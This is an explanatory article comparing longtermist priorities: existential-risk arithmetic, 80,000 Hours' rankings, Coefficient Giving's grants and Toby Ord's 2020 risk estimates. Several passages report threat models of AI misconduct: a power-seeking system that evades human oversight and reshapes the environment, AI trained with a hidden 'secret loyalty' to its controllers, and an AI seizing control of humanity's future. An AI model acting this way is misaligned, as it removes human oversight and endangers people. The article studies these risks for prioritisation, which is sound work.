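# Priorities among longtermist causes: AI safety, engineered pandemics, nuclear disarmament and institutional reform compared

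## The four causes and the arithmetic used to compare them

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. People who urge a long-term view of poverty or the climate usually mean decades, perhaps a century, while longtermists mean thousands or even millions of years (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). Their reasoning starts from an idea that few people reject, that a harm is no less bad for happening later. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a child who steps on broken glass that someone left in a forest. The cut is just as bad if it happens a hundred years later. The article adds that existing institutions neglect future people because they cannot vote or buy anything, and that there may be a great many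 of them. At one generation per century, a hundred million years would hold a million generations.

Longtermists have mostly looked for ways to stop humanity losing its future altogether. Four causes come up often: AI safety, engineered pandemics, nuclear disarmament and institutional reform.

AI safety is work to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. The main fear is power-seeking AI, meaning a system that gains and keeps unintended power because its goals differ from its developers'. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) links extinction most directly to a scenario in which such a system evades human oversight and pursues its goals without regard for human survival, for instance by altering the Earth's environment on a large scale.

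Biosecurity, the second cause, focuses mainly on engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of pathogens that someone has altered to spread faster or kill more people than natural ones. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd imagines ten diseases released at once, each as infectious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, with a three-month incubation period. Almost everyone would be infected before anyone had symptoms.

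Nuclear disarmament means reducing or abolishing nuclear arsenals, which shrank from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 by 2023. The worst scenario is a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the climate and harvests fail.

Institutional reform means changing political and legal institutions so that they give more weight to future generations or cope better with large dangers.

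The four causes differ in kind. Misaligned AI and engineered pandemics are dangers, each with many possible remedies. Nuclear disarmament is one of several remedies for the danger of nuclear war. Advocates of institutional reform hope it will reduce many dangers at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar view in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he argued that building humanity's general capacity to deal with the larger risks of this century matters more than guarding against small ones such as asteroids. Any arithmetic used to rank the four causes together has to allow for these differences.

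### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), names two forms besides extinction: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. Bostrom's scheme also includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but stays far short of the technology it could have had.

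A global catastrophe is less severe, and authors set different thresholds for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large tournament on these questions in 2022, required that more than 10% of people die within five years. It counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

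The ranking of two risks can reverse depending on whether one compares their chances of causing a global catastrophe or extinction. The tournament included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Hadshar and the institute reported that the superforecasters' median forecasts of a global catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, which makes nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely to cause one. For extinction, the medians were 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI, which makes nuclear weapons about a fifth as likely as AI to cause it.

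Longtermists care mostly about the second measure, for a reason that the philosopher Derek Parfit gave in 1984 and Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger gap lies between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much larger, since civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion more. Killing everyone is about 1% worse than killing 99% if only the present generation counts, but it also prevents all later generations from existing. The argument assumes that the survivors of the first war rebuild. If they never could, that war would be an existential catastrophe as well.

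### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Likelihood alone does not settle where an extra dollar should go. Longtermists usually split that question into three. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* has the following versions:

- Scale: how much good would it do to solve the problem?
- Tractability (the guide's word is "solvability"): if people doubled the resources going to the problem, what fraction of it would they solve?
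- Neglectedness: how much money or labour is already going to it?

Scale, solvability and neglectedness are defined so that multiplying them gives the good done per extra dollar. Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, solvability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. Because these factors vary by many powers of ten, 80,000 Hours scores each logarithmically, with two points for each factor of ten, so the scores can be added instead of multiplied.

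Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, leaving less for those who come later. Suppose that doubling the spending on either of two risks would reduce that risk by 1%. If the world spends $100 million on the first and $10 billion on the second, the 1% reduction costs 100 times as much for the second. Real differences can be this wide. Todd puts climate finance of all kinds at about $1.6 trillion, and spending aimed at the worst pandemics at probably under $10 billion.

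Ageing shows why all three factors are needed. Almost two thirds of ill health worldwide results from ageing in some way, and few institutes work on its causes. But many scientists believe ageing is very hard to prevent, so its high scores on scale and neglectedness may count for little.

Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to score, because it requires a guess about work that nobody has yet done. Scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score better than a broad one. "Malaria" looks better than "global health", for example, because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Disarmament is one of several remedies for nuclear risk, so it could score better or worse than the broader problem depending on how good a remedy it is, while the score for "AI safety" is an average over everything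 people do under that name.

### Value per dollar

For dangers that could end the human future, the three factors turn into one sum:

**value per dollar = (probability of the catastrophe × fraction of that probability removed × value at stake) ÷ cost**

Probability and value at stake together make up scale. The fraction removed for a given cost carries both tractability and neglectedness.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger has a 2% chance of ending humanity this century, a programme costing $1 billion would remove one hundredth of that chance, and a trillion future lives are at stake. The programme lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, from 2% to 1.98%. Multiplied by a trillion lives, that is 200 million lives saved in expectation (the average weighted by probability), or one life for every $5. The programme almost certainly makes no difference to whether humanity survives,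 but it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction.

This calculation applies directly to a danger. For a remedy such as disarmament, the fraction removed and the cost come from the remedy, but the probability is that of the danger it treats, nuclear war. For institutional reform, one has to add up a separate product for each danger that the reform would make less likely. A reform that removed a thousandth of every existential risk would be worth as much as a programme that removed a hundredth of one danger making up a tenth of the total.

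The fraction in the formula is a relative reduction. Cutting a 10% risk to 9% is a relative reduction of 10% and an absolute reduction of one percentage point. The same relative reduction in a 0.1% risk is an absolute reduction of only 0.01 percentage points. Writers often say only that a programme "reduces risk by 1%", and a reader who mistakes one sense for the other can misjudge the effect by a large factor.

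### Why the value at stake is so large

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the calculation. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people can live on it at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, then has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

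The arithmetic depends heavily on two moral assumptions, which Bostrom adopted as simplifications: that the value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. He regarded his factual assumptions as the most cautious available because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both raises his lower bound to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

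Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, estimate the number of future lives differently. If humanity lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century, the future holds 10¹⁴ lives. If biological humans settle the Milky Way, it holds 10³⁶. The expected number is the average over all such possibilities, weighted by probability, and long futures dominate it. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while even a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises the 10¹⁴ figure about a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and also test their argument on 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

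The size of a risk depends on the time span it covers. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over several periods. If the period risk is *r* in every century, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. A steady risk of 1% per century comes to about 10% over ten centuries and 63% over a hundred.

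Bostrom's multiplication requires an absolute reduction in cumulative risk, because only an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the whole billion years is worth 10⁻⁸ of all the lives in it. People today can mainly affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few. How much future they gain by doing so depends on later dangers, and it comes close to Bostrom's figure only if risk soon falls to a permanently low level, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. Critics dispute such calculations. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that they overstate by many orders of magnitude the value of reducing existential risk.

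### What cancels when causes compete

The enormous value assigned to the future may not matter, though, when choosing among the four causes. If two programmes protect the same future, its value appears in both calculations and cancels when one is divided by the other. The comparison then depends on the probability of each catastrophe, the fraction of that risk each programme would remove, and each programme's cost.

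The invented programme works on a danger of 2%. A second programme at the same price works on a danger of 0.5% and removes four hundredths of it. The second danger is a quarter as likely as the first but four times as tractable, so both programmes lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points. They tie whether the future holds a trillion lives or only the eight billion people now alive.

Greaves and MacAskill did this calculation for AI and for pandemics. For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century and judged that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert 1% of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. For pandemics, they assumed a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century and that $250 billion of spending would avert 1% of that risk. The ratios in the last column follow from their results.

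| Expected future lives | Lives per $100 spent on AI | Lives per $100 spent on pandemics | AI ÷ pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 | 5,000 |

AI's lead stays the same even though the assumed size of the future shrinks by a factor of ten billion from the top row to the bottom. Most of that lead comes from the assumed cost, which is 250 times higher for pandemics, rather than from the assumed probability of catastrophe, which is about 22 times higher for AI. The pandemic cost is the upper end of a range for strengthening health systems in general, which Greaves and MacAskill call very conservative. The AI cost is their own judgement, in a field where they say there is no hard quantitative evidence. A cheaper, better-targeted pandemic programme would close much of the gap even if the assumed probabilities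 stayed the same.

The size of the future does matter when comparing one of the four causes with something outside them. Greaves and MacAskill credit malaria nets with saving 0.025 lives per $100, counting only near-term effects. Pandemic spending falls just short of that figure in the bottom row and far exceeds it in the other two.

The value of the future also does not always cancel out when the four causes are compared with each other. An AI system that took control might fill the galaxy with other minds, and the size of the loss would then depend on what their lives were like. Better institutions might improve a future that was never in danger of being cut short. In such cases the futures at stake differ in value, and anyone comparing the causes has to estimate the difference.

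## What longtermist organisations recommend and fund

Two organisations have compared causes like these for years and publicly acted on their conclusions. 80,000 Hours ranks problems for people choosing a career. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, divides grant money among causes.

### How 80,000 Hours' list changed

The founders of 80,000 Hours started in 2009 with global poverty, then took an interest in factory farming, and only later turned to dangers that threaten future generations. The organisation first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. Todd, one of the founders, says it chose to focus on AI in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

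Of the ten problems scored in 80,000 Hours' 2016 list, AI ranked first and health in developing countries last, with a more than thousandfold gap between them, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. AI shared the top category with research into how to set priorities and with promoting effective altruism, the movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. 80,000 Hours now describes both AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016, but pandemics were not yet in the top category on that list.

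80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* (2022) gave the highest priority to AI, catastrophic biological risks, priorities research and building effective altruism. Nuclear security, institutional decision-making and extreme climate change formed a second group, followed by factory farming and health in poor countries. A separate list held issues that might deserve the highest rank but that 80,000 Hours had not investigated enough to judge, including great-power war and stable totalitarianism (a dictatorship that lasts indefinitely).

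In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change down its problem rankings and factory farming up. Funding was a major reason, according to *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024). Climate finance had nearly doubled in a few years, to $1.265 trillion a year, while efforts against factory farming received about $410 million. 80,000 Hours still expected climate change to cause many millions of avoidable deaths, but thought an extra person could usually do more good elsewhere. It placed factory farming roughly level with "smaller existential risks" such as nuclear weapons, and below dangers such as AI, which it thought might plausibly have a single-digit or even double-digit percentage chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century.

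80,000 Hours made its largest change in April 2025, when it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. It explained in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, that laws and norms for AGI had not yet settled, and that it could bring more people into the field before they did. Todd reports that the median estimate of the time left until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus has fallen from 50 years to five since 2020.

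80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might fail. It kept its older articles online but planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it accepted that this would leave other causes more neglected. It suggested that someone else start an organisation to give careers advice on biosecurity and nuclear security where they do not overlap with AI. 80,000 Hours warns that its views on problems unrelated to AI rest mainly on past research and are unlikely to stay current. In 2026, the lower part of its list, including how nuclear war compares with climate change, therefore mostly reflects older work.

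In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its problem list and removed nuclear weapons and institutional decision-making as separate entries, as described in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprinted the list's order as of January 2026.

| Problem | Place in 2022 | Place in January 2026 |
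|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI | Highest priority, within AI as a whole | 1 |
| Extreme power concentration | Not ranked; stable totalitarianism a possible priority | 2 |
| Engineered pandemics | Highest priority, within biological risks | 3 |
| Emerging challenges | No such category | 4 |
| Great power conflict | Not ranked; a possible priority | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons | Second group | Part of great power conflict |
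| Institutional decision-making | Second group | Not listed |
| Factory farming | Below the priority areas | 6 |
| Wild animal suffering | Not ranked | 7 |
| Global health | Below the priority areas | 8 |
| Climate change | Second group, for extreme risks | 9 |

The "emerging challenges" category includes the moral status of digital minds, weapons that AI could help people create, the governance of outer space, and the possibility that competition pushes people to gradually hand control to AI.

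### Extreme power concentration

The second entry covers scenarios in which AI helps a small group, such as a company's leaders, a government or an army, seize power and keep it. This differs from power-seeking AI because the systems may do exactly what their controllers want. One worry is a "secret loyalty", where developers train a system to advance the interests of whoever really controls it while it appears to serve the public. If governments, armies and businesses all came to use such systems, people might not notice the problem in time.

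In the 80,000 Hours *Narrations* version of her profile of this problem, Rose Hadshar points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that power is still fairly widely spread. AI could change this in at least two ways. It could replace human workers, whose cooperation powerful people now need, and it could speed up AI research so much that one developer gains a lasting lead.

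A seizure of power counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, like the lasting dystopia in Ord's definition. Humanity would survive, so the loss would depend on how bad life was under the new rulers and for how long. This makes a seizure of power harder than a pandemic to compare with extinction.

80,000 Hours ranks such power grabs second partly because only a handful of people work on them, and it thinks an extra person might do even more good there than on AI takeover. It does not claim to know how likely or severe the power grabs would be, and it allows that the problem may look smaller once more people have studied it.

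### What happened to nuclear weapons and institutions

Nuclear weapons have never been at the top of 80,000 Hours' priorities. Its *Nuclear weapons* recommends the field but rates it as less pressing than the highest priorities. It puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50%, and the chance that such a war causes an existential catastrophe in that time at around 0.01%. A 1% risk from AI would be a hundred times as large. An earlier article, in the organisation's 2022 guide, argued that it was hard to put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next century below 0.3%, which is thirty times the newer estimate.

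In June 2025, 80,000 Hours merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. It said it did so because nuclear risks are a major part of the most worrying wars between great powers, a reason unrelated to these numbers. Its *Great power conflict* therefore includes work on how states govern and control nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have slipped in the ranking mainly because 80,000 Hours put new problems ahead of them. Their category is now fifth, and two of the entries above it, extreme power concentration and emerging challenges, were not ranked in 2022.

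Enthusiasm for improving institutional decision-making has cooled since 2017. Moss, Clayton and Green recall that Jess Whittlestone, in a profile that year, called it "among the most pressing problems to work on", since better decisions in important institutions could help with almost every other problem. 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* later recommended it less confidently than other areas, because the people consulted disagreed a good deal about what to work on. Candidates ranged from forecasting and prediction markets to voting reform and the governance of AI companies. 80,000 Hours guessed that 100 to 1,000 people worked full-time on the kinds of reform it found most exciting, while many more researchers and consultants worked on decision-making in general.

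80,000 Hours then removed institutional reform from the list in June 2025, together with priorities research and building effective altruism. All three were "meta" problems, ways of getting better at solving other problems, and 80,000 Hours had always found it difficult to rank them against the problems they were meant to help solve. Institutional reform raises the same difficulty in the value-per-dollar formula, where its benefit is a sum over many dangers. 80,000 Hours said it still considered such work very important, and noted that its own strategy is "meta" too. The absence of institutional reform from the list is therefore poor evidence that longtermists think little of it. Part of the subject has also come back among the emerging challenges, as AI tools that could improve decisions at critical moments.

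### Which assumptions drive the order

80,000 Hours names four views as probably the most important and controversial influences on its list. The first is that AGI is likely to transform the world and could arrive very soon. The second is that existential and other catastrophic risks deserve special attention because of their extreme scale. The third is that all future generations matter, and that some events today could affect them for a very long time. The fourth is that problems should be judged by the expected value of working on them, so a problem can be worth working on even when it is very uncertain whether the work will have much effect.

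Someone who rejected all four would see less reason to single out AI and would rank factory farming and global health higher. If that person also gave no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. But 80,000 Hours adds that someone who cares about neither future generations nor animals, but expects transformative AI as soon as 2030, would plausibly still put AI and biological risks at the top, because both threaten people alive now.

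On this account, the top of the list depends more on a forecast about AI than on longtermism. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI progress might plateau or that its risks might be lower than it thinks, and says that factory farming or global health might then be more promising. For a longtermist who came to doubt the forecast, engineered pandemics would be another obvious candidate, as the highest entry on the list that does not depend on AI. However, 80,000 Hours expects AI to make that danger worse too.

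### Coefficient Giving's money

Judging by the size of its grants, Coefficient Giving has shifted towards AI and biosecurity even faster than 80,000 Hours. The following figures come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and those for AI cover technical safety research, security and building up the field.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected for the year |
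| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Yet the balance between AI and biosecurity funding has hardly changed. AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. The ratio for 2026 appears similar, though the comparison is harder because one figure is a full-year forecast and the other is a running total.

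The head of this grantmaking gives two main reasons for the urgency. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, perhaps within a few years. The head has also come to expect it sooner because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write code, the revenues of AI companies and daily experience with the systems. The second reason is that many new donors may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years, and funding them now should help the field make better use of later donations.

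Both of these arguments concern timing, not whether AI is more dangerous than Coefficient Giving used to believe. The first is specific to AI, while the second applies to every field Coefficient Giving funds and is the reason given for expanding in biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. A year's commitments can therefore include money that recipients will spend over several years.

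### Funders who divide money differently

Longview Philanthropy, which runs its own funds and advises donors, is much smaller and gives nuclear weapons more prominence. In 2025 it directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects. It has one grantmaking programme for AI and one for nuclear weapons policy, and describes both as among the largest in their fields. It also set up the *Emerging Challenges Fund* for smaller donors who wanted to support work on several emerging dangers at once. The fund launched in August 2022, has granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors, and is closing in 2026.

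On nuclear weapons, Longview works with Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give effectively, and with PAX sapiens. The three founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a $10 million effort to revive philanthropy in the field. Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and the consortium chose 12 projects, about one in forty, awarding them a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). The number of applications suggests that more projects would accept funding if it were available, but it does not show how many of the rejected ones were good.

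AI safety receives far more funding than nuclear work. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That is as much as the entire nuclear consortium, and the decision took 12 days from the first conversation.

80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend only around $30 million a year on nuclear risk, so a few million dollars more is a large addition. A donor could therefore find a nuclear grant worth making even if they think the existential risk from nuclear war is low and AI is the greater threat.

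### The next dollar and the ideal budget

All these choices concern where to put extra resources, given what everyone else already does. Setting a budget for the whole world is a different task and can produce the opposite ranking of causes.

In a hypothetical case, doubling spending on problem A always does three times as much good as doubling spending on problem B, and the world now spends $30 billion a year on A and $1 billion on B. The best split of that $31 billion would be three to one, or about $23 billion for A and $8 billion for B. But the next dollar does ten times as much good on B, because doubling A's funding does three times as much good but takes thirty times as much money. A list for the next donor should therefore rank B above A until B's funding reaches a third of A's.

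80,000 Hours makes lists of this second kind. It says that the list would need to be totally different if everyone followed its advice, and that the world would not function if everyone tried to prevent an AI takeover. It wants even its own readers to spread out across issues. In its 2022 guide, it suggested that perhaps 50% should work on the top issues, 30% on secondary ones and 20% on thirty or more others. One reason is that returns diminish as more people work on an issue. Another is that people who explore a new field may discover that it deserves a higher place. The list's own history gives some support for this. Great power conflict and stable totalitarianism both appeared in an earlier 80,000 Hours collection of little-explored issues, when many of its advisers thought 5–20% of the effective altruism community's resources should go to such issues. Great power conflict now ranks fifth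 on the list, and the successor to stable totalitarianism ranks second.

80,000 Hours also thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in a job that better suits their talents and circumstances, which could easily outweigh a difference of a few places on the list.

Ranking by the next dollar also depends heavily on how one measures neglect. In 2024, 80,000 Hours put climate finance at about ten times global funding for biosecurity. Its current page gives a figure of $1–2 billion a year for preventing engineered pandemics, about a five-hundredth of funding for climate change. The fifty-fold difference presumably comes from counting only work on engineered pandemics instead of all biosecurity. On the 2016 scoring scale, a factor of fifty is worth more than three points. A narrower definition should also lower the score for scale, and without that adjustment the problem will look much more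 urgent than it is.

### What the choices are evidence of

If a grantmaker funds every project above a single standard of good done per dollar, its total for each field depends on how many projects clear that standard and how much they cost. Coefficient Giving's figures therefore do not imply that AI is five or six times as dangerous as pandemics. AI safety is expensive, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for larger budgets for computing power and competitive salaries. It also says that staff time is the main thing that prevents it from doing more, so a field in which it has experienced grantmakers can grow faster than an equally promising one in which it does not.

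An organisation that plans to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in a year must think the danger is serious and the work useful. But when both organisations favour AI, that should not count as two separate findings, because they influence each other. 80,000 Hours says it relies mainly on research and advice from people working on effective altruism, AI and existential risk. Its examples include Coefficient Giving and Forethought, a research group that William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set up in Oxford. In 2022 it also named Open Philanthropy as a source. Coefficient Giving, in turn, sends people who want to enter the field to 80,000 Hours' AI resources and job board.

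The wider community is not an independent check either, because its priorities may partly reflect 80,000 Hours' list. 80,000 Hours reports that the 2024 survey of effective altruists again found the organisation highly influential. Longview is not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy, which made several grants to it, including one for its nuclear security grantmaking.

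## Toby Ord's estimates of 2020

Any ranking of these causes depends on how likely each danger is. Much of the later discussion starts from a table in Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives his best guess of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord had been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since it was founded, so his figures are not an independent check on its rankings.

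| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
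| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All together | 1 in 6 |

The rows add up to about 19%. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is closer to 18%, roughly Ord's estimate of 1 in 6.

Institutional reform has no row because it is a remedy rather than a risk, but the third and fourth rows, which cover unforeseen and "other" dangers, are relevant to it. The "other" dangers include lasting dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments, and nobody can design a targeted programme against the unforeseen ones. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out, anyone who accepts these two figures has a reason to favour broad work, such as improving institutional decision-making, over work on nuclear war or the climate.

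### What the figures cover

The figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. Ord dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before most of the deaths. For an asteroid impact, that would be the last day people could still launch a mission to deflect the asteroid or store enough food.

The figures also allow for humanity's efforts to respond, as Ord explained in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If people carried on mostly ignoring the dangers, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He expects near misses with AI and biotechnology to alarm people into acting, which roughly halves his estimate. He suggested that 1 in 3 might be the better headline figure, since it is closer to the risk that people could remove, but he found the "business as usual" scenario it assumes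 hard to define.

Ord warns that his estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI, 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics and 0.03% to 0.3% for nuclear war. The first two ranges overlap, so the estimates don't settle whether AI or engineered pandemics pose the greater risk, but both ranges are above the one for nuclear war.

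*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* expresses doubt that anyone can know such numbers to within a factor of three. It also describes Ord's AI estimate as ambiguous. His chapter mostly discusses an AI system seizing control, but it mentions a gradual handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse as further threats, and he does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it does not, his view implies a total risk from AI above 10%.

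### Artificial intelligence

Ord's 10% estimate is the product of two guesses. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future.

The data behind the 50% are opinions. Ord says that typical AI experts and the public both give about that figure. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, points out that the experts' answers depend heavily on wording. Researchers asked when AI would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2061. Those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2138, which is outside Ord's hundred years. Forecast dates have since become much earlier. Someone who now thought superhuman AI was nearly certain this century, and kept Ord's second step, would get nearly 20%.

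The 20% is Ord's judgement, which he supports with an analogy. Humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and work together. A more capable system would take away that advantage. Ord also notes that the people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He expects developers to disagree about how large the danger is, and those who think it small to go ahead.

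Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a 2% estimate of the risk from AI would not be very different from his own 10%, because in such an uncertain area a little evidence can change someone's estimate by a factor of five. He thought the right actions would also be much the same. That may be true for deciding whether to work on AI safety at all, but not for ranking it against other causes, because at 2% AI would fall below Ord's own figure for engineered pandemics.

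Ord also said he was not claiming that AI would cause extinction. A system that went badly wrong might keep humans alive because they interested it and use them for its own ends, but humanity's potential would still be lost.

### Engineered pandemics

Ord has something close to data on natural dangers, because *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 1 in 500 million, so the natural risk must be much lower. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study of the genus *Homo* that puts the risk below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. He also cites a warning that this survival record does not reflect the fragility of modern civilisation.

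Engineered pathogens have no such record. Only a couple of centuries have passed since the Industrial Revolution, and by the same reasoning, humanity's survival over that period is compatible with a risk of 50% per century. Ord therefore argues from motive. Natural selection favours deadliness only when it helps a pathogen spread, whereas a person designing a weapon may intend to kill.

Ord considers accidents in laboratories that engineer more dangerous pathogens, biological weapons built by states, and attacks by small groups that want to kill everyone. He thinks laboratory accidents contribute little risk, because the altered strains are only somewhat worse than wild ones. Over a century, small groups worry him most. They have fewer resources than armies, but new techniques soon spread from leading scientists to students, and the more people who can use them, the more likely it is that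 one of them wants a global catastrophe.

Ord does not break his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics into steps. When asked how much he had left out of the book for fear of helping an attacker, he replied, "Quite a lot." He accepts that readers should not simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things.

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) found that the chapter contains mostly facts that sceptical experts also accept, and no argument leading from them to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Ord writes that the Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and plague. Thorstad quotes an expert who says the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle, which Ord does not mention. A large study of risky pathogen research for the US government modelled at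 most 80 million deaths.

Thorstad is right that the published argument does not yield Ord's estimate. His evidence is weaker as a case for a much lower estimate, because Ord's covers a century of further progress in biotechnology, and what the Soviet programme or the laboratories of the 2010s could do is little guide to that progress.

### Nuclear war

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war combines a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century with a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He had expected a higher figure when he began his research, but changed his mind largely because the scientists now working on nuclear winter do not suggest that it could cause extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan, an early researcher on the subject, thought it could. Even in a nuclear winter, New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could probably keep fishing and maintain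 an industrial society.

Climate models provide some evidence for this estimate, but the 5% is a judgement about politics, and the 2% mostly reflects what the models may have missed. The world had nuclear weapons for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, and a future arms race could produce far larger arsenals. The 2% also depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Ord has met people who put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others who put it at 10%. He notes that civilisation arose independently more than five times, which is encouraging, but industry arose only once.

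The nuclear row leaves out the indirect harm of war. Ord estimates that wars between great powers add more than one percentage point to existential risk this century, partly by making other dangers worse. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war itself, so a nuclear programme that also made such wars less likely would be worth more than that figure alone would justify.

### The reassessment of 2024

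In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

Climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely. According to Ord, people lowered the risk by cutting emissions, whereas the narrower range is evidence that the risk had been lower all along.

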